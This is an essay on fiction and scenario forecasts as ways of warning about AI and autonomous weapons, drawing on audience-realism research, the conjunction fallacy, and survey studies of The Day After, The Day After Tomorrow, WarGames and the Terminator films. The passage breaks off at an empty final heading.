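# Fiction as a Way of Warning About AI, and How Audiences Judge Its Realism

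## Formats for warning about a technology, and what audiences mean by realistic

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often take the form of stories. Campaigners make short films about killer drones, researchers write accounts of the next few years with specific dates, and film studios have made movies about runaway machines for decades. Most people who make these works hope audiences will take a danger seriously before it arrives. Arguments about the works tend to be about whether the story is realistic, but viewers use that word to mean several things. It can mean that a work looks real or that the events it describes are likely, and a work can have either quality without the other.

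Autonomous weapons are a useful example because film-makers and military planners have both told stories about them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same definition, but it leaves a lot open. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, note that people apply the term to drones, ground vehicles, robot soldiers and even computer viruses, and they argue that imagination fills the gaps. Some of that imagination is official, since military planners use invented accounts of the future to inform real decisions, as one form of what they call red teaming. States also keep most of the development secret, so the public has few facts to check a story against.

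### One danger, four formats

A documentary about a small armed drone that picks its own target and kills the wrong person would have to start from something that has already happened. The director might interview the family of a man whom a drone killed and an engineer who worked on its software. The director claims that these people exist, that they said these words and that the strike took place. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, a review of research on how stories affect people, point out that makers of non-fiction work under norms of truthful portrayal like those in journalists' codes of ethics. Viewers can check names, dates and places, and can complain if the editing twisted an interview. But if the engineer predicts on camera that such drones will be everywhere in five years, the footage proves only that the engineer made the prediction.

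Near-future fiction is set a few years ahead and uses technology that exists or seems about to. The best-known example about AI is *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny killer drones. Its makers didn't need a real victim. Green and Appel write that fiction writers are free to create characters, incidents and whole societies with no counterpart outside the story, though they may also try to get real things right, as a reporter would. The audience can check details of the technology, such as whether a cheap chip can recognise a face or how long a small drone can stay in the air. The events are invented, so the audience can't check them or catch the writer in a lie about them. But the story still implies that something like this could happen, which is the claim that matters most to a campaigner.

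A scenario forecast is a dated story of the future that its authors offer as a serious guess at what may happen. *AI 2027* has drawn the most attention. A forecaster writing about drones might say that a border force switches off the operator's confirmation step in March 2029 and that the first wrongful killing follows in August. This is a stronger claim than the film-maker's, because it concerns what may well happen and roughly when. Readers can test the reasoning at once and the dates later, which makes this the easiest of the four formats to prove wrong. An author can also weaken the claim by calling the details illustrative, and readers then have to work out which parts to hold the author to. Professional futurists have long written similar scenarios. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes how researchers in futures studies gather expert panels,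 write accounts of possible futures and then reason backwards to the events that might lead to them.

Rahwan and his co-authors propose a different method, which they call science fiction science. They would put present-day people into a controlled, interactive simulation of a technology that does not exist yet, change one feature at a time and measure what the participants do. In the drone example, half of the participants might have ten seconds to veto a strike and the other half two. The researcher claims only that people in this situation behaved in this way, and anyone with the same software and enough volunteers can repeat the test.

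Rahwan and colleagues' earlier Moral Machine experiment shows the scale that such studies can reach. It asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and it collected more than 40 million decisions. The weakness of such studies is in generalizing from the simulation to the future. Experimenters normally ask whether a laboratory result holds in the real world, but Rahwan and colleagues concede that the world being simulated does not exist yet and may never exist. People are also poor at predicting their own feelings, even about situations they know well. The numbers these studies produce describe people imagining a future, though they can look like a forecast. Military war games, which Bareis and Bächle trace back at least to the 19th century, have a similar problem.

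### What viewers judge when they judge realism

Perceived realism is researchers' term for how real an audience judges a portrayal to be. In group discussions for *Reading realism* (Hall, 2003), people described several standards they used to judge whether media seemed real. Green and Appel list five of them: plausibility, typicality, factuality, consistency within the story and the persuasive quality of the images. In *Perceived Realism* (2014), Cho, Shen and Wilson found the same five in responses to persuasive stories on three topics.

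An invented film, *Harbour Watch*, shows how a story can be realistic in one sense but not in another. In 2029 a port leases armed drones to stop smugglers. A software update removes the requirement for an operator's confirmation, and one night a drone kills Dana, an electrician on the late shift. Her brother spends the rest of the film proving that no human chose her as a target.

Plausibility is the judgement that the events could occur in the real world. Most viewers find *Harbour Watch* plausible because they know that drones carry weapons and that software recognises people. A drone engineer may doubt that such a small machine could stay in the air all night. Hall found that her participants raised plausibility more often than any other standard.

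Typicality is how close the events are to the audience's usual experience. Hardly anyone has been hunted by a drone, so the film is not typical, except in the scenes where Dana and her brother quarrel about overtime. Factuality is the degree to which the story portrays a specific real person or event. The film is not factual, because Dana and the port are invented. A documentary about an actual strike would be factual even if the footage were bad.

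A story is consistent if its events don't contradict each other. Early in *Harbour Watch*, the brother learns that the drones cannot see through smoke, but in the last scene a drone follows him through a burning warehouse without any explanation. This is also a failure, though it doesn't depend on what real robots can do. The images, however, are excellent. The drone's footage stutters and glares like a cheap camera's, and the news bulletins look like real ones.

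A viewer who cares about the images will say in a survey that *Harbour Watch* is realistic, while the engineer may say it is not, and both could be answering honestly. *Cultivation and the Perceived Realism of Stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2012) discusses a study that asked viewers of a hospital drama to rate it as realistic, believable and credible. The ratings helped to explain the association between viewing and a good opinion of doctors. But because the question was so open, researchers cannot be sure what viewers meant by their ratings. The same caution applies to any headline figure for how many people found a film about AI realistic.

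The standard for realism also depends on the format. Busselle and Bilandzic argue that people can judge non-fiction by its accuracy and by whether its events are representative. People judge fiction by its plausibility, and the further a story's world departs from ours, the fewer of its details have to match. Some viewers object when a cowboy's six-shooter never runs out of bullets but accept a *Star Wars* soldier who can fire forever. If one group rates a documentary six out of seven for realism and another gives a drama the same score, the two groups have probably used different standards.

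### Which failures break the spell

*Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2008) offers a model of why audiences accept some kinds of unreality and not others. In this model, viewers build a mental picture of the story's world, people and events, and keep updating it. They start by assuming that the story world works like the real one. When new information doesn't fit the picture and nothing in the story explains it, they stop building the picture and start objecting.

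They sort unreality into three kinds. Fictionality is the fact that somebody invented the story. A failure of external realism is an unexplained clash between the story and the real world, and a failure of narrative realism is a clash within the story itself. Their example of an external failure is a police officer in 1960s East Berlin who answers a mobile phone. The phone stops being a problem if the officer turns out to belong to a secret agency decades ahead of its time, because the viewer then has an explanation for it. They argue that fictionality hardly disturbs viewers, who notice it at the start and do not think about it again unless prompted, and that it even helps by preparing them for a world with somewhat different rules.

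If they are right, a maker of near-future fiction doesn't need to worry much that the audience knows the film is made up. In *Harbour Watch*, the drone in the smoke would be a bigger problem than the missing port. A writer who sets a story in 2029 gains some freedom but has to account for whatever has changed since the audience's own year.

Their article is a theoretical model, and some parts of it have better evidence than others. The evidence that consistency matters is fairly good. Readers slow down when a character described as a vegetarian eats a cheeseburger, and Green and Appel report a 2022 experiment in which readers found stories set in the past less realistic and less engaging when they contained modern technology. The evidence is weaker for the claim that knowing a story is fiction makes no difference. Most studies that label the same text as fact or fiction find no difference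 in absorption, but some find differences in reading speed or in how critically people read. This dispute matters for the controlled experiments on AI stories.

In their 2012 chapter, Busselle and Bilandzic argue that people notice when something in a story seems unreal but seldom notice when it seems real. Viewers of a mystery, for example, think of the detective as someone with a case to solve, not as a realistic or fictional detective. Busselle and Bilandzic conclude that asking survey respondents how realistic a film was may prompt them to look for faults they would not otherwise have looked for, and so may understate how far they accepted the film while watching it. They suggest asking instead whether anything seemed hard to believe.

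The different standards also seem to be linked to different responses. Cho and colleagues found that plausibility was associated with emotional involvement, and typicality with identification with a character. Consistency and good images were associated with a better opinion of the message. All three responses predicted attitudes. A campaigner who wants viewers to feel for Dana might therefore get more from the quarrel about overtime than from a better drone. This is a guess from one study of persuasive stories on other topics, and audiences may respond differently to near-future fiction.

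### Absorption, and why it may quieten objections

Researchers call absorption in a story "transportation." Green and Appel define it as a state in which attention, emotion and imagery concentrate on the story's events. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire after the reading or viewing, in which people rate statements about, for example, their mental involvement in the narrative, typically from 1 to 7. Transportation varies in degree, and a person may drift in and out of it during one film.

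Transported viewers may be less likely to argue back because arguing takes mental effort that the story is already using. Busselle and Bilandzic add that people seem to accept a statement in the act of understanding it and need further effort to reject it, so a busy or hurried person rejects fewer falsehoods. Another possible reason is that stories tend to show a consequence where a leaflet would assert it. A reader can respond to a leaflet's claim that autonomous weapons kill the wrong people by asking how often this happens, but a scene of Dana crossing the yard makes no explicit claim that a viewer can easily contradict.

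There is respectable evidence that stories reduce resistance. A 2020 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), which Green and Appel cite, found that people argued against stories less than other kinds of message, and felt less angry and less pushed around, even when the persuasive purpose was obvious. An earlier meta-analysis of 76 articles found that people who were more transported by a story also had beliefs, attitudes and behaviour closer to the story's.

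That second result is hard to interpret. People may change their minds because a story absorbs them, or a story may absorb them because they already half agree with it. Green and Appel report signs of the latter. For example, people who believed in their own luck became more absorbed in an advertisement about a lottery win, at least when nothing distracted them. Realism ratings are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Members of Hall's discussion groups called programmes realistic when the programmes moved them, so a high realism score may partly reflect how moved the viewer was.

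Stories can make people argue back less, but this does not always help the person with the better case. In work that Green and Appel describe, stories made people pay less attention to arguments, so a story may work better for a weak argument and plain facts for a strong one. A 2015 meta-analysis in the same review found that statistical evidence had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while narrative evidence had more effect on intentions. A campaigner with sound evidence about autonomous weapons might therefore weaken the case by turning all of it into a film.

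Viewers are also selective about what they believe from a story, and adopt general claims more readily than details tied to its setting. Some viewers of a political drama come away with new views on its policies, though they know its president is fictional. Similarly, viewers of *Harbour Watch* could come to believe that armed drones make mistakes nobody answers for, even though they know the port is invented. Even a warning may not prevent this. In one experiment, researchers told some readers that a story about a student dropping out of school did not represent a typical case, but the story still shifted their beliefs about why students drop out.

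### Plausible is not the same as probable

Plausibility is the judgement that something shown could happen, while probability is how likely it is to happen. A plausible event can be very improbable, such as a given lottery ticket winning next week. A film can persuade people that a drone killing like Dana's is possible without giving them any reason to think it likely, and a survey that asks only whether the film was believable will not show which of the two viewers had in mind.

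Detail makes the confusion worse. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied violations of the conjunction rule, which says that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. The rule holds because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. People often judge the combination to be more probable anyway, which psychologists call the conjunction effect or conjunction fallacy.

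In April 1982 the two psychologists asked 245 students in Canada to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half gave an average estimate of 2.2% for a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half gave an average of 3.1% for an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The second event is a special case of the first, yet the students judged it more likely, presumably because the earthquake made the flood easy to picture.

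Experts did no better that July at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, did the same kind of exercise on world politics. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. The other group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break at 0.47%, more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability then raises their estimate for the whole story.

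How often people make this error depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the higher figure to the narrower group. When they asked about numbers of men out of 100, only 25% did. It may therefore help to ask readers of a scenario in how many futures out of 100 the whole sequence would happen. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the result to futurists, whose predictions become more appealing but less probable with each added detail.

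Suppose a scenario forecast about drones has five steps, each 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is about 33%.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| A government buys drones that can recognise targets | 80% | 80% |
| It lets them fire without confirmation in a closed zone | 80% | 64% |
| Commanders extend the zone to a town | 80% | 51% |
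| A drone kills a civilian by mistake | 80% | 41% |
| The government keeps the drones in service | 80% | 33% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. A reader can therefore be right to find each step likely, even though the whole story will probably not come true. With ten such steps, the probability falls to about 11%. Dates and names also lower it, since each narrows the set of futures that would match the story.

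The 33% figure covers only this one route, so the total chance of the danger could be higher. A government might come to tolerate killings by autonomous drones through a war, a theft or a bad contract that the scenario never mentions. If there were a one-in-five chance of that in the futures where the chain breaks, the total would rise to about 46%. Tversky and Kahneman also noted that reasoning by scenario favours outcomes that arrive by a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over equally probable ones that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan that fails. A critic who shows that a dated forecast is improbable in its details has therefore shown little about how likely the danger itself is. The vividness of the route is not evidence for the danger either. Tversky and Kahneman write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome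 is feasible, but can be highly misleading as the main instrument for judging probability.

There are two questions to ask about each film, forecast and experiment. The first is whether the audience found it realistic, and answering it requires knowing who was in the audience and whether they were judging the pictures, the plot, the facts or how likely the events were. The second is whether that judgement changed what people believed or what they and their governments did. A viewer can find every frame of *Harbour Watch* convincing and agree that it could all happen, but still think it is somebody else's problem.

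## Earlier disaster films and their measured effects: WarGames, The Day After and The Day After Tomorrow

*WarGames*, released in June 1983, is a thriller about a teenager who uses his home computer to dial into a military computer that simulates nuclear war, thinking it belongs to a games company. When he starts a game, the military computer comes close to launching real missiles. President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on its opening weekend, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*.

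According to Fred Kaplan's 2016 New York Times essay, *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Reagan summarised the plot at a White House meeting a few days after seeing *WarGames* and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think." Government agencies then exchanged memos and studies, and 15 months after his question Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* dates the meeting to 8 June and adds that nobody else in the room had seen the film.

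Both of these retellings take the exchange from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so it rests largely on one author's research. In his account, Vessey needed only a week to answer, which suggests that specialists already knew how exposed the computers were and that the film's contribution was limited to making a president ask. Reagan's question was about plausibility, which Vessey could check but few cinemagoers can. The question and much of the policy that followed concerned break-ins. In the exchange, neither man mentions the other danger in the plot, a machine that nearly starts a war by itself.

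### A president who was already worried

Forty years later, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills the crew. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, had watched the film with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about." Fortune (2023) published the remark that day. Two days later, in another article, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order.

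Reed claimed less than that, and allowed that Biden was worried before he saw the film. The record of Biden's meetings supports this. The Independent reported that in the preceding months he had met his science advisers twice to discuss AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings and pressed technology executives on what it could do. The policy was therefore already under way. Reagan's question, the answer he received and the paperwork that followed are all on record, whereas the only evidence for the film's effect on Biden is an aide's word that it added to his concern. It may have done, but that evidence can't show what the order would have looked like without the film.

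### The Day After: what changed and what didn't

ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. About 100 million Americans watched it, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception. The story follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman through the attack and the radiation sickness afterwards. The makers described the film as apolitical, and they turned down help from the Department of Defense, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. But the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions to call Reagan a liar about whether people could survive a nuclear war.

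Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons on both sides, organised viewing parties for *The Day After* and sent out discussion kits. Conservatives feared the effect on viewers that campaigners hoped for, and the publisher of *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria." Doctors in one antinuclear group cleared their schedules for the following day to help distraught viewers, but the hotlines received few calls. Some viewers, including children, were badly upset, but Overpeck found that newspapers led with them even when the same articles quoted just as many calm viewers.

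*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey of 510 people before the broadcast and 418 after it, all on the same night. Support for a mutual nuclear freeze did not change, and neither did opposition to unilateral disarmament or opinions about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The only noticeable change came when people were asked whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a leading Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Before the film, 47% declined to name either man, and afterwards 58% declined. A later article from the same project, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. Secretary of State George Shultz may have contributed to it by appearing on ABC straight after the film to explain that preventing such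 a war was already American policy.

With samples of that size, the survey would probably have missed a shift in freeze support of less than about five percentage points, which could still be millions of people. But the survey was large enough to rule out the mass conversion that campaigners hoped for and conservatives feared.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much more. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and compared people who had watched the film with people who had not. After the broadcast, respondents thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. They also felt more passive about the prospect and less confident that their own political actions could help prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak described these reactions as "depressive." Yet respondents were also more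 likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

Many of these changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had contributed to the film's impact. This may explain part of the disagreement with Adams. By the evening of the broadcast, his first group of respondents had already seen weeks of magazine covers and televised arguments, so their answers already included any effect of the publicity. His survey therefore measured roughly the effect of the film alone, while Schofield and Pavelchak's measured the combined effect of the film and its publicity.

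The two teams do not really disagree about the film's effect on policy preferences. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the film and cited fourteen reports, including two earlier ones by Schofield and Pavelchak, that found no effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy. The samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and the researchers questioned people minutes, days or months after the broadcast. Fiske suggests several reasons, including that about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for a rise, and that the film did not discuss policy. Viewers did become gloomier about what would follow an attack, including the supply of food, medical care and shelter. Fiske's general explanation is that putting an issue at the front of people's minds strengthens whatever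 reaction they already had.

Overpeck gives an example of this from two families followed by a television news programme. The Levys supported nuclear deterrence, and Gene Levy dismissed the film as propaganda. His wife, Helene, said it might or might not be factual, but you had to consider who had made it. The Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it was a slap in the face for complacent people. Both families agreed that the film argued against deterrence, but none of them could name a scene they agreed or disagreed with. Helene's answer shows that asking about a film's realism may reveal little, because she judged its accuracy by its makers rather than by anything on the screen.

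The evidence on whether *The Day After* led people to act is mixed. Fiske found that people rang an antinuclear telephone line and contacted campaign groups, mostly for information, but did not flood the White House, Congress or the newspapers with letters and calls. Fiske also found that antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about the issue often and believing that they could do something about it. The film made people think about the issue more for a few weeks but did not give them that belief. Schofield and Pavelchak found that confidence in political action fell, whereas most of the studies that Fiske reviewed found no change.

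A film could also have an effect through one powerful viewer. GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) interviews David Craig, a television producer and academic whose book argues that *The Day After* helped to end the Cold War. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed." But he concluded from it that research into missile defence, a programme he had announced eight months earlier, should move faster, and he went ahead with new missiles in Europe because he thought they would push the Soviets back to the negotiating table. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. It may have changed Reagan's thinking more slowly, but that is much harder to establish than the documented effect of *WarGames*.

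### The film's reputation among people who warn about AI

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on mobilising the public about the risks of AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list *The Day After* among films that "have proven successful" in making an issue more prominent in people's minds and in mobilising the public. They cite Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) for this, and add in a footnote that the film affected both public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons.

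The claim about salience is sound if it refers to a few weeks and attributes the effect partly to the publicity. The claim about mobilising people is half right, because more people said they intended to act and some asked for information, but researchers found no surge of protest. The footnote is mostly wrong. People's expectations about surviving a war changed, but their opinions on nuclear policy did not, and Schofield and Pavelchak do not claim otherwise. They contrasted their findings with polls about government policy, which had given the impression that the film had no effect.

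The error matters to the paper's argument that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people because the danger seems abstract and remote from their lives. *The Day After* looks like a counterexample, which Trippenbach and colleagues explain by noting that in 1983 many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If the film didn't mobilise the public or change its views on policy, there is much less of an exception to explain, and the case supports their argument better than they realised.

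### The Day After Tomorrow: more concern, but not more belief

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, which Twentieth Century Fox released in May 2004, global warming shuts down the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic. Storms strike around the world, and a new ice age buries New York in snow. Some climate scientists were seriously discussing a shutdown of the current, but in the film it happens unrealistically fast. The film was therefore a good test of whether an exaggerated story makes people worry more about a real danger or dismiss it.

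After seeing the trailers for the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, the climate communication researcher Anthony Leiserowitz arranged a study of the American public. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) reported two national surveys, one a week before the film's release and the other four weeks later, with extra interviews of people who had seen it. In a later essay, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers thought that warming was likely to bring more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age, and more willing to say that they would change their own behaviour.

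Leiserowitz takes this as clear proof that a film can have social impact "at scale." He controlled for demographic and political differences between viewers and non-viewers, but people who were already interested in the climate may have been more likely to buy a ticket. Only about 10% of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the entire 11-point gap, it would have raised concern across the population by about one point. Leiserowitz also found that Americans who called themselves concerned were often not actively worried, which helps explain why they ranked global warming low among the country's problems.

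For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed people seeing *The Day After Tomorrow* at a cinema in Norwich, England, on five occasions in June 2004. They approached people who had just bought a ticket and asked them to fill in one questionnaire before the film and another straight after it. Of the 404 people who started, 301 finished both. Only 5% had come because they were interested in climate change or environmental films, while 74% had liked the trailer, so this audience included few committed environmentalists who might have inflated the results.

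Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. This is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. About 61% gave the same answer as before, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. Many had little room to become more concerned, since the starting average was already close to the top of the scale.

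Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of plant and animal species also rose, although the film is about neither. Lowe and colleagues thought the film might have created a general unease about what people are doing to the planet. The study had no control group, so answering the same questions twice may have affected the results. But concern about poverty, AIDS, terrorism and genetically modified food hardly changed, which makes that explanation less likely. Other events are also an unlikely explanation, because the two questionnaires were only a few hours apart.

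Although the audience came out slightly more concerned about climate change, they thought it slightly less likely that they would experience it in their own lifetime. On a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain), their average estimate fell from 5.55 to 5.32, or about 0.13 SD. This was smaller than the rise in concern but still statistically significant. Lowe and colleagues summarise it as a fall in belief in extreme events, which goes a little beyond the question they asked. For the sudden change that the film depicts, they give only one figure, 4.34, near the middle of the scale, so they cannot show whether that estimate rose or fell.

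A month later the researchers invited participants to discussion groups, and eleven came. Their comments suggest why the estimates fell. One asked how anyone could freeze the world in a day and found the whole film unbelievable as a result. Busselle and Bilandzic expect this kind of conflict with the real world to break a viewer's acceptance of a story. Another was frustrated at not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started" and thought the film would have had more effect if that had been clear. A third said it was a million miles away, like fantasy. Several said they would have taken the same material more seriously from the BBC. But one participant said that seeing the knock-on effects of a failing ocean current had made them more real than a page of statistics.

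These results don't directly contradict the American ones. Leiserowitz asked whether global warming could or was likely to cause certain events, and viewers were more inclined than non-viewers to say yes. Lowe and colleagues asked whether respondents expected to experience climate change themselves. A viewer could come to believe that an ice age is possible but decide, because the film was so extreme, that nothing like it would happen soon. The American study compared viewers with people who hadn't seen the film, so it provides less direct evidence of how the film affected individual viewers' beliefs.

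### Publicity, and how long the effects lasted

In all of these surveys it is difficult to separate a film's effect from the effect of the talk about it. *The Day After* is the clearest case, because people who hadn't seen it changed in many of the same ways as those who had. Since the publicity reached both groups, comparing them can understate the combined effect of the film and its publicity. The comparison can also mislead when the groups differ in other ways. *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) found that 63 students felt more negative about nuclear weapons after watching *The Day After*, while students who had not seen it became more favourable towards nuclear war. Steyaert suggested that publicity had made non-viewers think about nuclear war without the film's frightening images, but acknowledged that most similar studies had not found this.

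The evidence on *The Day After Tomorrow* covers what people did as well as what they told researchers. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart collected traffic figures for six websites about global warming from April to June 2004. Visits rose from about 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. The increase must have begun with advertising and news coverage, because the public had not yet seen the film. Two research institutes that waited until the release date to launch their pages about the film missed the first week of extra interest.

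The effects on audiences faded quickly too. The increased attention to nuclear war after *The Day After* lasted only a few weeks in the studies Fiske reviewed. Right after the Norwich screenings of *The Day After Tomorrow*, 44% of the audience said they would do more about climate change. A month later, one discussion group member said the film had led to more recycling at home. Others said they had wanted to do something but didn't know what, or that everyday life had taken over. One person expected to stop thinking about the subject "until the next thing triggers it to the forefront."

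## The Terminator image: what surveys and interviews show

In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, a military computer system called Skynet becomes conscious and sends armed robots to wipe out humanity. Because this image has been around for forty years, researchers can't question people before and after it appeared, as they could with *The Day After*. Instead, they have looked for its influence in other ways, such as asking people which films they have seen, or reminding some of them of the films before asking for their opinions.

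### A dispute about where the fear comes from

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies humanitarian campaigns, surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through the polling company YouGov. About 55% opposed the weapons, including 39% who opposed them strongly, and nearly a fifth weren't sure. Carpenter discussed the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics.

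Critics blame films for much of this opposition. Gregory McNeal, a columnist at Forbes, said that campaigners against the weapons used "scare tactics" and that the phrase "killer robots" was central to their campaign. Ed Finn of Arizona State University wrote in the New York Times that stories about killer robots were "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because they influence decisions about real systems. The defence analyst Paul Scharre asked in a book whether we would "fear autonomous lethal machines" without the *Terminator* films. A 2018 article for the Estonian defence think tank ICDS quotes this question and argues that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers understand, and mostly for the worse.

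Campaigners say the fear is reasoned. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said in 2008 that he could see no way for autonomous robots to tell fighters from civilians, as the laws of war require. His argument doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious or rebelling.

The answer matters to governments because the laws of war appeal to the "dictates of public conscience," and diplomats can more easily ignore public opinion if it comes from an action film. But both explanations could be partly right, since a film can draw attention to a real danger.

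### How campaigners handled the films

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended campaign events to find out what part science fiction played in their work. She had already described the campaign's tactics in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers.

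According to that article, the films were a problem for campaigners even before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. Journalists had referred to *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in reports on military robots since at least 2007. When Sharkey's committee asked humanitarian disarmament groups for help, they refused because of the hype, worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears.

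By then the groups had decided to use the label themselves. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, explained the reasoning to Carpenter with a line from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought it effective to mention science fiction at the start and then turn to the real world. Campaigners used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it, but spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" to governments and military lawyers. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said its first press release had told journalists that the campaign was not talking about the Terminator.

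In May 2014, government delegates and experts discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Carpenter reports that no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor. The references came from speakers who wanted to dismiss the campaign's case as hype. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and said he would take an "objective" view instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

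Carpenter wrote her 2016 article to rebut what she called myths about the campaign, and she relied partly on campaigners' accounts of their own motives. The campaigners did not avoid films altogether. The article's bibliography lists a piece by Wareham titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages," published on the campaign's website in February 2014. This fits the tactic Garlasco described better than it fits a rule against film references.

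### A survey experiment on the words "killer robots"

If the label frightens people, those who hear it should oppose the weapons more than those who hear a neutral term. Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 people tested this by varying the wording. Half were asked about weapons in dry military language, and half were asked about "lethal robots." A later question asked some respondents about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and others about a campaign to ban "killer robots." In a post for Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reports that any difference the wording made was very small and within the survey's margin of error.

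Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis in 2018 as *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, and summarised it for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. This description matches the 2013 survey so closely that the data are probably the same. If so, the 2018 paper is a better analysis of the first study and doesn't independently confirm its findings.

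| What differed between respondents | Who decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The label, "killer robots" or a neutral term | The researchers | No significant difference |
| Film questions before or after the weapons questions | The researchers | No significant difference overall |
| How many science fiction films people had seen | The respondents, over many years | The heaviest viewers were more opposed |
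| Film questions first, among the heaviest viewers only | The researchers chose the order, but not who was a heavy viewer | Opposition was stronger still |

The pattern held only for the most devoted fans. Carpenter had found in 2014 that people who had seen *The Terminator* were no more opposed than people who had not. Young and Carpenter conclude that films may influence a subculture of fans but have no measurable effect on everyone else.

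The link between heavy viewing and opposition does not show that films caused the opposition, because people choose what they watch. Someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy stories in which they go wrong, and someone interested in technology may both watch the films and read about real drones. Question order may also have strengthened the link. Half the respondents listed their films just after giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and a person who has just called such weapons horrifying may find it easier to remember films about them.

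The effect of question order among fans is better evidence of cause, because the researchers controlled the order. Reminding fans of the films probably made them more hostile to the weapons, at least for a few minutes. But few people in the sample were fans. If the heaviest viewers made up a tenth of the sample, the comparison would be between about 50 people who saw the film questions first and 50 who saw them last, and a handful of unusual answers could produce a gap.

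The experiment found no general effect, but it could have missed a small one. With 500 people in each group, a gap of less than about six percentage points would fall within the margin of error, so the label could still have changed the views of a few people in every hundred. Even a larger sample wouldn't answer Scharre's question, which requires comparing Americans with people who have never heard of the Terminator. The experiment compared people who had just been reminded of killer robots with people who had not, and both groups had lived in the same country with the same films and headlines.

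### Reasons people give

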